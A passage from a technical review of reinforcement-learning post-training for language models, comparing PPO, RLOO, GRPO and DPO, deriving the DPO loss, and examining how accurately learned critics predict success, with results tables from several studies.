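The unbiasedness proof assumes rollouts from the current policy, so it applies only to the first gradient step on a batch. After that, the data are slightly off-policy and clipping discards some of the correction for this, so the average update no longer exactly equals the true gradient. Each update also changes the policy, and therefore the values the critic must predict.

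Reducing the variance of each update does not guarantee better final performance. Pan and colleagues' method switches between the critic and the mean reward, using whichever has the lower estimated variance. They prove that its advantages are never noisier than the better of the two at any step, and conclude that the method never performs worse than using either one throughout. The proof does not support this conclusion, because a noisier update can lead the policy to answers that a less noisy one would have missed, and every later batch depends on how earlier updates changed the policy. Their trials do support it on the four tasks they tested, where the switching method scored highest each time.

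Yu and colleagues' experiments show that an analysis of the average update can leave out a lot. They trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and two altered versions, one multiplying the advantages of correct answers by ten and the other dividing them by ten. By the identity given earlier, and setting aside clipping and length, all three have the same average update direction on any single prompt and differ only in noise and in how they weight prompts. Yet the version that amplified correct answers quickly lost variety in its outputs and did worse when allowed many attempts. The version that reduced their weight beat ordinary GRPO on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With 256 attempts, it matched the model from before reinforcement learning, while ordinary GRPO fell below that model on two of three benchmarks. However, the reduced-weight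 version could become unstable late in training.

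## Trials on human-preference tasks, including DPO

Only trials can settle whether a less noisy update leads to a better model, and the first trials of critic-free methods took their rewards from human preferences. Most of these trials date from 2023 and 2024 and used models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, so they are now dated. Lambert still credits several projects of this kind with showing the promise of simpler methods, after ChatGPT's success led many early efforts to build on PPO.

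### Taking PPO apart

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and to reply to users in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues. They used Pythia-6.9B for both tasks and also Llama-7B for the dialogues. For a given task and base model, every method that needed a reward model used the same one. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 1,000 test prompts against reference summaries or the replies that people had preferred.

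Some of the methods fall between PPO and RLOO. "Vanilla policy gradient" keeps the critic only as a baseline (λ = 1) and has no clipping. The REINFORCE version replaces the critic with the average of all rewards so far. RAFT samples several answers and trains the policy to imitate the best one.

| Method | Use of a critic | Summaries: win rate | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
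| PPO | Baseline and bootstrapping | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Baseline only | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | None | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | None | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | None | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, 4 answers per prompt | None | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| DPO | None | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

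Replacing PPO with vanilla policy gradient raised the win rate by 3, 7 and 20 points. Removing clipping alone had made no meaningful difference, so bootstrapping from the critic more likely caused PPO's lower win rates. Replacing the learned baseline with a running average added between 0.3 and 3 points, but with 1,000 test prompts a two-point gap can easily arise by chance. On these tasks, the critic was no better as a baseline than a running average.

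A separate test of λ supports this. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama on the dialogues with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and each increase in λ gave a higher reward.

Ahmadian and colleagues' explanation is that training a pretrained model requires less variance reduction. Earlier studies had found REINFORCE too noisy for language, but those studies started from random or weak models. A fine-tuned model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. After the first token of a reply, the Llama model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely next token and over 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They argue that updates are therefore unlikely to be destructively large, and that it isn't worth accepting bias to make them steadier.

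The results fit the argument against bias better than the claim that variance hardly matters. RLOO beat REINFORCE by up to 10 points, and it differs mainly in using a better baseline and averaging over more answers, both of which reduce variance without adding bias. The trial compared methods at equal numbers of training steps, so RLOO with four answers per prompt trained on twice as many answers as RLOO with two and needed more computation.

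PPO's result on the Llama dialogues may also reflect a poor run. Its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for vanilla policy gradient, 61 for RLOO with four answers and 104 for DPO. Ahmadian and colleagues asked GPT-4 which reply was more helpful, and a reply of about a dozen words will often lose that comparison. They also tried only two learning rates for PPO. On the same dataset, another group's PPO run, described below, beat the preferred replies 57% of the time and lost to them 22% of the time, though it used the newer Llama 2 and a different prompt for the judge.

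RLOO's advantage over RAFT suggests that bad answers are worth learning from. RAFT discards every answer except the best, while RLOO also makes the answers that scored below the others less likely. Neither method has a critic, so critics don't explain the difference. RAFT's performance also dropped more when Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward, because noise can change which answer scores highest.

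### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the objective that PPO maximises in preference training, which is the reward minus a KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best policy for this objective has an exact formula, and that the formula makes it possible to train on the comparisons directly. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty:

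$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

First, find the policy that solves this. Define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore $\pi_r$, which is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward answers. Nobody can compute it directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer.

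Next, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Then bring in the comparisons. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model. The policy in effect gives each answer an implicit reward, $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is positive if the policy makes the answer more likely than the reference model does. Write $\hat r_w$ for the implicit reward of the preferred answer and $\hat r_l$ for that of the rejected one. Fitting these rewards to the recorded comparisons by maximum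 likelihood gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\right]$$

A gradient step on this loss moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ is 0.5. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, the implicit rewards differ by 1. The policy then implies a 73% chance that people prefer $y_w$, and the weight falls to 0.27. A pair's influence on training therefore shrinks as the policy ranks it correctly by a wider margin.

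DPO's update closely resembles that of RLOO with two answers per prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that RLOO then also raises the log-probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the difference between their rewards. The two methods weight the pair differently. More importantly, RLOO samples both answers from the current policy, while DPO takes them from a stored dataset that another model may have written.

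DPO removes the reward model, the critic and all sampling during training, leaving only the policy and the frozen reference model. Rafailov and colleagues also claim that DPO is more stable. They interpret $\beta \log Z(x)$ as a value function for the prompt, which PPO has to approximate with a critic or another baseline to keep its updates from becoming noisy. This term cancels exactly in DPO. It also cancels in two-answer RLOO, because adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change their difference.

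DPO gets no feedback on new answers from the policy. If training leads the policy to produce an answer unlike either one in a stored pair, no reward model scores it and no later update corrects it.

### Token-level values in a DPO model

The derivation treats a whole answer as one choice, which seems to leave no room for credit assignment. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeated it one token at a time and arrived at the same loss. When the only reward comes at the end, the best policy for the KL-penalised objective satisfies, at every token before the last,

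$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

At the last token, the final reward takes the place of $V^*(s_{t+1})$. The right-hand side has the same form as a token's advantage in ordinary reinforcement learning, but $V^*(s)$ is a "soft" value, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference model's continuations from $s$. The differences along an answer add up to the final reward minus $V^*$ at the prompt. The prompt's value cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, as $Z(x)$ did.

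The earlier two-step task, with success rates of 90% after a good first step and 10% after a bad one, illustrates this. If the policy from that task is the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the soft values are 0.62 at the start, 0.93 after a good step and 0.16 after a bad one. The ideal policy therefore has a log-ratio of +0.31 for a good first step and −0.46 for a bad one. If an answer starts well and then fails, the first step's log-ratio is still +0.31, and the failure is attributed to the second step, whose log-ratio is −0.93.

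These values describe a policy that has reached the optimum. The updates that lead there do not separate good steps from bad ones, because the gradient above pushes down every token of a rejected answer with the same weight, including those in the good first step. Differences between tokens can emerge only over many comparisons, as good steps appear more often in preferred answers. RLOO distinguishes good steps from bad ones in the same way.

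There is little evidence that trained DPO models come close to this ideal. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the Reddit summaries, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000 and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The model's log-ratios changed mainly at the wrong words. They describe this evidence as qualitative and say larger studies are needed. They also used the model to search for better summaries. Keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points on 256 test posts. With more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell, which they interpret as over-optimisation.

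The same work explains why the probability of the preferred answers often falls during DPO training. The log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, averaged over the reference model's own answers, equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is negative once the policy differs from the reference model. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers lose probability on average. Some of that probability goes to answers that nobody has compared.

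### Trials of DPO against PPO

DPO did better than PPO in the trials that introduced it. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on the Reddit summaries and measured a win rate of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in training, the rates were 36% and 26%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

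The GPT-4 result in that last comparison depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary over PPO's 54% of the time when told to consider conciseness, but only 47% of the time when told simply to pick the better summary. Rafailov and colleagues found that, under the simpler prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Small gaps in win rate therefore need some caution, in this trial and in others judged by a model. The dialogue task had no proper PPO run. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model, but it did no better than its base model, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a stand-in.

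*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) came to the opposite conclusion. It argues that DPO can shift probability to answers outside its data, and illustrates this with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two answers a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has zero probability, so a policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises it. PPO's KL penalty would rule that policy out, since the reference model never produces the third answer.

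The proof requires the reference model to give the third answer exactly zero probability, but a language model never assigns a token exactly zero probability. If the third answer had even a tiny probability, a reward model could fit the single comparison and still assign that answer a huge reward, and PPO would then raise its probability too. In practice, PPO differs from DPO because it samples from the policy, so the reward model and the KL penalty both act on any new responses the policy starts to produce. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO found the optimal policy even though its reward model had similar errors.

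Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on the HH dialogues with PPO, DPO and iterative DPO. In each round of iterative DPO, the policy generates new answers, a reward model labels them as better or worse, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. GPT-4 preferred PPO to ordinary DPO in 42% of cases and DPO in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%. A reward model not used in training gave average scores of 0.611 to DPO, 0.678 to iterative DPO and 0.718 to PPO. Training on the policy's own answers thus closed about three fifths of the gap in average score between DPO and PPO, without a critic.

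The safety experiments used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness in this table is scored relative to a model that the dataset's creators released.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general instructions only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| Then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Then PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| With extra fine-tuning on safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
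| With the same extra fine-tuning, then four rounds of iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| With the same extra fine-tuning, then PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

DPO did badly when the answers in its dataset looked unlike anything the starting model would write. Extra fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers narrowed that mismatch and improved results. Iterative DPO, which trains on fresh answers from the policy, raised safety to PPO's level, but helpfulness stayed far below PPO's. PPO's critic might explain the remaining gap, but there are two other differences. Iterative DPO generates new answers only between rounds, and it learns which of two answers is better but not by how much.

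*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 review, summarises the 2024 trials as showing that PPO can beat DPO when carefully tuned. On the HH dialogues, tuning hardly mattered. Xu and colleagues' plainest version of PPO, with a batch size of 64, scored 0.706, and adding normalised advantages, larger batches and a slowly updated reference model raised this only to 0.718. Tuning mattered much more on programming problems, where the reward came from tests instead of preferences. On the introductory problems in APPS, a set of competitive programming tasks, the plain version cut the share solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 18.0%, while the fully tuned version raised it to 44.4%.

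Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, with each method on each of five preference datasets. DPO learned from the comparisons directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same comparisons and sampled answers to the same prompts. PPO's average score over 11 benchmarks was higher than DPO's for all five datasets, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points.

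| Area | PPO minus DPO, average over five datasets |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Following instructions | +0.1 |
| Overall | +0.7 |

PPO scored higher than DPO in coding on every dataset, but its gain in safety came almost entirely from one, a set of votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, where PPO's safety score was 79.4 and DPO's was 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was on average 0.2 points lower than DPO's. Ivison and colleagues suggest that PPO's gain in reasoning may have come from the PPO models' much greater tendency to write out their working.

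Scores depended more on the data than on the algorithm. DPO's overall score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across these five datasets, a spread nine times as large as PPO's average lead. PPO again scored higher in a later run on Llama 3 8B, by 64.9 to 64.1, although a sentence in the paper's text reverses the order.

### Where the answers come from

Where DPO performs worse than PPO, the gap cannot be attributed to its lack of a critic, because the two methods also train on different data. DPO trains on stored answers, while PPO trains on answers that the current policy has just generated and a reward model has scored.

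| Method | Answers used in training | Reward model | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stored | No | No |
| Iterative DPO | The policy's own, refreshed between rounds | Yes | No |
| RLOO or GRPO | The policy's own | Yes | No |
| PPO | The policy's own | Yes | Yes |

Comparing DPO with PPO changes three things at once: the critic, the reward model and the use of fresh answers during training. Comparing RLOO with PPO is a closer test of the critic, though the two also differ in clipping and in the number of answers per prompt. In Ahmadian and colleagues' trial, RLOO, which has no critic, beat DPO on every task. This suggests that fresh answers and a reward model can be enough to beat DPO. REINFORCE, which uses a cruder baseline, beat DPO on the summaries but lost on the Llama dialogues, so fresh answers alone did not guarantee a win.

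Ivison and colleagues expect their results to carry over to methods like REINFORCE. They found, for instance, that PPO can use prompts for which nobody has compared answers. PPO raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 46% to 62% when it used prompts from the GSM8K training set and a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Any method that samples answers and scores them could use such prompts, but ordinary DPO cannot, because it needs a labelled pair of answers for each prompt.

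According to Ivison and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues found in 2024 that when the best answers lie far from what the starting model tends to write, it matters whether training samples from the current policy and whether it actively lowers the probability of bad answers. RLOO does both without a critic, while RAFT does only the first and DPO only the second.

It is less obvious why fresh answers should help. The reward model is trained only on the stored comparisons, and the policy's new answers add no information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and the two-stage route through a reward model have the same optimal policies if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and both optimisations succeed exactly. Under those conditions, sampling new answers brings no benefit.

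An experiment to find out where practice departs from the theorem trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries with the DPO loss in both arms. One arm learned from the stored preference pairs, and the other from the policy's own answers, labelled by a reward model. Neither arm had a critic and both used the same optimiser, which removes the main confound in the DPO–PPO trials.

Swamy and colleagues found evidence against several explanations for the advantage of fresh answers, including that online training stays closer to the reference model. The hypothesis they found the least evidence against, and the one they favour, is that judging is often easier than writing. A fairly simple rule may be enough to tell a good summary from a bad one, while a policy that writes good summaries is more complicated. A reward model can then be easier to learn from the comparisons than a policy. Online training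 fits the reward model first and then searches only among policies that score well under it, whereas DPO has to find a good policy directly.

If they are right, PPO's advantage over DPO comes from the reward model and the sampling, so RLOO and GRPO should have the same advantage over DPO. The advantage should then also be smaller on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing one.

### A three-way trial from 2026

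*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) compared PPO, GRPO and a variant of DPO at reducing social bias in text from Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. The preferences came from three language models instead of people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet took turns picking the most and least biased sentence from sets of four, and a small reward model learned to score sentences from their choices. PPO and GRPO trained with this reward model on about 21,000 prompts, while the DPO variant used stored pairs of answers to the same prompts. GRPO gave the best results on all three bias benchmarks and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. PPO and the DPO variant made smaller gains.

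Reddy and colleagues conclude that group comparisons suit subjective tasks because a critic cannot find a reliable baseline when rewards are so noisy. They cite the reward's standard deviation, which averaged 0.067 during GRPO training and 0.143 during PPO training. But a narrow spread of rewards does not show that the gradient was steady, and it would also appear if the policy's answers had become more alike. Both methods made three passes through the data, but GRPO drew four answers per prompt, so it probably learned from several times as many answers as PPO did.

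The critic in this trial seems to have been nearly useless. Its loss fell only from 0.251 to 0.213. The rewards had a standard deviation of 0.143, so a critic that always predicted the average reward would have had a squared error of about 0.02 (the variance), a tenth of the actual loss. This comparison is rough, because the critic's targets also include the KL penalty and the training code may rescale them. Still, the subjectivity of human preferences is unlikely to explain so large an error, because the reward model is a fixed network that always gives the same sentence the same score. The losses are consistent with a critic that had barely begun to learn, in which case PPO's weaker result would be little evidence of what a well-trained critic can do.

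## How accurately learned critics predict success

Several groups have measured critics directly during training runs to test whether they supply the token-level credit that is supposed to justify training them. In mathematics, the ordinary critics they measured mostly did not supply it.

### Two ways to grade a critic

The direct way to measure a critic's accuracy is to stop an answer partway, sample many continuations from that point with the same policy, and count how many succeed. The success rate estimates the true value $V^\pi(s)$, so the gap between it and the critic's prediction estimates the critic's error. This takes a lot of sampling. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checked 64 answers at 19 intermediate points each, with 128 to 256 continuations per point, or at least 155,000 continuations in total. Even 256 continuations leave a margin of error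 of about six percentage points when the true success rate is 50%.

Explained variance is much cheaper, because it needs only the rewards and predictions that PPO already has:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V(s))}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

Explained variance equals 1 if the critic predicts every outcome exactly and 0 if it always predicts the same number. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trained models to use tools, measured final values of 0.76 and 0.79 on held-out rollouts for critics of two sizes.

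Even a perfect critic usually has an explained variance below 1, because part of the outcome depends on tokens the policy has not yet written. In the two-step task, a perfect critic predicts 0.9 or 0.1 before the second step and has an explained variance of 0.64. Explained variance also ignores constant errors, so adding 0.3 to every prediction does not change it.

A high explained variance doesn't show that a critic can assign credit within an answer. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts in a batch 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that predicts only each prompt's success rate has an explained variance of 0.64 across the batch, but zero among answers to the same prompt. GRPO gets most of this information from the group mean, without a second network.

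*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tested how well nine critic checkpoints separate correct from incorrect answers to the same problem. Ten versions of the policy each wrote 32 answers per problem for 512 problems. Given one correct and one incorrect answer that had both finished within the length limit, the critics ranked the correct one higher 61% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across the nine checkpoints, this ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with explained variance. However, two measures that both improve as a critic trains will tend to correlate. Ranking finished answers is also easier than judging a single step.

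### Why negative explained variance means extra noise

The reward can be written as $R = V^\pi(s) + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the luck of the remaining tokens, and the critic's prediction as $V(s) = V^\pi(s) + \delta(s)$, where $\delta$ is its error. Call the variances of the true values, the critic's errors and the luck $S$, $E$ and $N$. The luck averages zero from any given point, so it is uncorrelated with both of the others. Advantages computed with a constant baseline then have variance $S + N$, and those computed with the critic have variance $E + N$. Substituting these into the definition gives the result that Pan and colleagues prove:

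$$\text{EV} = \frac{(S+N)-(E+N)}{S+N} = \frac{S - E}{S + N}$$

Explained variance is negative exactly when the critic's errors vary more than the true values do. In that case, subtracting the critic's predictions from the true values adds more variation than it removes.

The backwards critic from the two-step task predicts 0.3 after a good first step and 0.7 after a bad one. Its errors are −0.6 and +0.6, so $E = 0.36$, while $S = 0.16$ and $N = 0.09$, which gives an explained variance of −0.8. The second step's advantages have a variance of 0.45 with this critic, compared with 0.25 with a constant baseline.

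### Ranking the next step

Kazemnejad and colleagues used sampled continuations to test PPO's critic and also to replace it. They found that on reasoning tasks, the critic often misjudged partly written solutions and ranked alternative next steps from the same point barely better than chance.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report numerical results from a similar test. They froze the policy, an eight-billion-parameter model, and trained critics to predict its success on mathematics problems until the critics stopped improving. They then gave a critic several possible next segments of a solution and checked whether the segment it scored highest also had the highest success rate over sampled continuations.

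| Candidate segments | Critic picks the best | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 50% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 25% |
| 8 | 20.4% | 12.5% |

Some of these misses may be harmless, since choosing the second-best segment matters little when it is nearly as good as the best. But the critic had advantages that it lacks in a real run, where it has to keep up with a changing policy. Its mean squared error on problems like those in training was 0.067, which corresponds to a typical error of about 26 percentage points.

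Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size. The average error hardly changed with size, although the error varied sharply between repeats. They suggest that one pass through a network of fixed depth may be too little computation to judge a partial solution. Critics that reason in text first, or that see the reference answer, can predict success more accurately.

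Ranking is a hard test for a critic because it depends on differences between predictions. If the errors at two points were independent and each had a standard deviation of 0.26, the error in the difference would have a standard deviation of 0.37, far more than most steps change the chance of success. Errors at neighbouring points are probably similar and partly cancel, but the critic must still detect the small change between the points, and ordinary critics seem to fail at this.

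### Step-level credit without a critic

Kazemnejad and colleagues' alternative, VinePPO, estimates the value at each step of a solution by sampling a few continuations from there and averaging their rewards. A step's advantage is the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it. Bootstrapping does the same calculation with a network's predictions instead of fresh samples. VinePPO's estimates are noisy but unbiased, so their noise averages out over many solutions, whereas a critic's bias would remain.

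VinePPO assigns credit to individual steps without a critic, which GRPO and RLOO cannot do because they sample only from the prompt.

Estimating values by sampling continuations takes a lot of computation. If a solution has ten steps of equal length and eight continuations are sampled from the start of each, assigning credit within that one solution takes as many tokens as 44 complete answers, even though the continuations get shorter as the solution proceeds. At a success rate of 50%, each estimate still has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two successive estimates has a standard error of 0.25. Li and colleagues point out that the computation grows as answers get longer. The method also has to be able to restart from any point, which is easy with plain text but harder if the policy has been changing files or using a website.

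In Kazemnejad and colleagues' runs, each round of training generally took longer with VinePPO, but it passed the best performance of the methods it was compared with in fewer gradient steps and less total time. It also had higher test accuracy at any given training accuracy. These results are some of the best evidence that accurate step-level credit helps, because replacing the critic with better value estimates improved the runs.

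### Predictions that stay flat within an answer

Li and colleagues describe a more specific failure, which they call value flattening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 or 0 at the end and λ = 1. The measured success rate often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points in an answer, while the critic's prediction barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. They chose the answers they plot for their large jumps, but the pattern also holds when they compare changes across the evaluated points.

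During training, the critic got better at telling successful answers from failed ones. This measure pools answers to different prompts, so part of the improvement may be better recognition of easy problems, which a group mean can also identify. The critic was supposed to add predictions that vary within an answer, but that variation shrank as training continued.

Flat predictions do the most damage when PPO bootstraps. If the critic predicts the same value $v$ at every token, all the one-step errors are zero except the last, and GAE reduces to

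$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{T-t}(R - v)$$

At λ = 0.95, the factor $\lambda^{T-t}$ shrinks so quickly with distance from the end that the update raises or lowers the probability of the answer's last words but has almost no effect on the reasoning that led to them. At λ = 1, every token gets the same advantage, $R - v$, and GRPO's advantage is uniform in the same way.

Li and colleagues propose two causes. The first comes from the critic's training target, which is the same final reward at every token. Write $v_t$ for the predictions in one answer and $\bar v$ for their average. The critic's loss on that answer, averaged over its tokens, splits into two parts:

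$$\text{mean}\left[(R - v_t)^2\right] = (R - \bar v)^2 + \text{Var}(v_t)$$

The second part is the variance of the predictions, so the loss on any single answer penalises variation. Averaged over many answers, however, the loss is still lowest when the critic predicts the true values. In the two-step task, a critic that always predicts 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25, while a perfect critic has 0.17. The penalty can therefore explain why a critic learns slowly from limited data, but it would not keep the predictions flat if training had enough data and the network could represent the true values.

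The second proposed cause is redundancy. Neighbouring points in an answer share nearly all their text, and Li and colleagues found that they also produce similar gradients in the critic. Training on every token therefore repeats much the same update thousands of times, which makes the critic's predictions at neighbouring points more similar.

Their remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, with a fourth at 95% for long answers. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and the policy's update rule does not change. The error in predicted changes within an answer fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points, although these are also the points at which the new critic was trained. The policies improved as well:

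| Average accuracy | 4B, mathematics | 4B, other reasoning | 8B, mathematics | 8B, other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 37.6% | 52.0% | 48.5% | 64.4% |
| GRPO | 39.3% | 56.4% | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| SP³O | 45.6% | 59.3% | 50.5% | 66.4% |

The gains are large for the smaller model and modest for the larger one. Changing only how the critic is trained can take PPO from slightly worse than GRPO to clearly better.

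It's less clear that the remedy works for the proposed reasons. The benefit mostly remained with eight training points per answer and largely disappeared with 16 or 64, which fits the redundancy account. But three randomly placed points gave 36.6% on mathematics, below ordinary PPO. Random points in a long answer are rarely close together, so they should have avoided most of the redundancy too. It seems to matter that the points are fixed, or that they reliably cover the later part of the answer. Adding the point at 95% cut the rate of repetitive output from 18.3% to 1.1%.

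Li and colleagues also trained critics on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. As they enlarged the grid, the critics' predictions became smoother and less accurate. They kept the training settings fixed, so the critics for larger grids may simply have needed more training.

### Switching the critic off when it adds noise

If explained variance shows when a critic is harmful, a program can check it during training to decide whether to use the critic. EVPO, Pan and colleagues' switching method, makes this decision separately for each prompt. It uses the critic as the baseline when explained variance is positive, and otherwise uses the average reward of the prompt's rollouts. EVPO keeps training the critic in either case, so it saves no memory compared with PPO.

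The case for switching comes from a PPO run on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 steps, while gradients were unusually large and the success rate was low and unstable. Using the average reward instead of the critic for the first 50 steps sped up learning, as did training the critic alone for 200 steps before updating the policy. Both changes also helped on FrozenLake.

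Pan and colleagues also added random noise to the predictions of a trained FrozenLake critic, and performance fell as the noise grew. Since such noise leaves the average update unchanged on the first gradient step, the result suggests that variance alone can do serious harm. But it does not support their description of zero explained variance as a "performance collapse boundary". Noise with a standard deviation of 1 already pushes explained variance below −2 when rewards are close to 0 or 1, yet they report complete collapse only at a standard deviation of 10. Below zero, a constant is a better baseline than the critic, but training can get worse gradually on either side of zero.

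The main trials used Qwen2.5 models, with three billion parameters for the games and WebShop and seven billion for mathematics. In WebShop, the model must find and buy a product that matches a description. StarPO-S is a version of PPO that filters out rollouts with little variation in reward, and DAPO is the GRPO variant that discards uniform groups.

| Best validation success rate | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
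|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| StarPO-S | 45.5% | 35.9% | 17.8% | 37.1% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 38.5% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

PPO beat GRPO by a wide margin on the three multi-turn tasks, and the two performed about equally well in mathematics. Part of that margin may come from tuning, because Pan and colleagues chose learning rates by how much PPO improved on the untrained model, then used the same rates for GRPO. Each validation set had only 32 problems, sampled 16 times, so the differences of a few points in mathematics could easily be due to chance, but EVPO's lead on Sokoban is too large to explain that way.

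EVPO fell back on the average reward often at the start and less often later, as expected if the critic was improving. The exception was FrozenLake, where the fallback became more common again after about step 80, when training stalled. Pan and colleagues also tried switching at explained variances of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, but zero gave the best results on both tasks they tested. They acknowledge that they have no guarantee for explained variance estimated from few rollouts.

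Using only the critic or only the constant also wastes information. At zero explained variance, the two are equally good baselines, and if their errors are unrelated, an even mixture has half the error variance of either. Under the assumptions of Pan and colleagues' derivation, the critic's ideal weight is the slope from regressing rewards on its predictions, and we can estimate that slope from a batch of rollouts. Pan and colleagues say instead that the ideal mixture can't be computed, because it depends on the unknown true values. Venkatraman and colleagues' TETHER method is similar to the regression approach. It mixes the critic's prediction with the average reward of the other answers in the group, in the proportions that best predict the observed rewards.

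### Accuracy and usefulness

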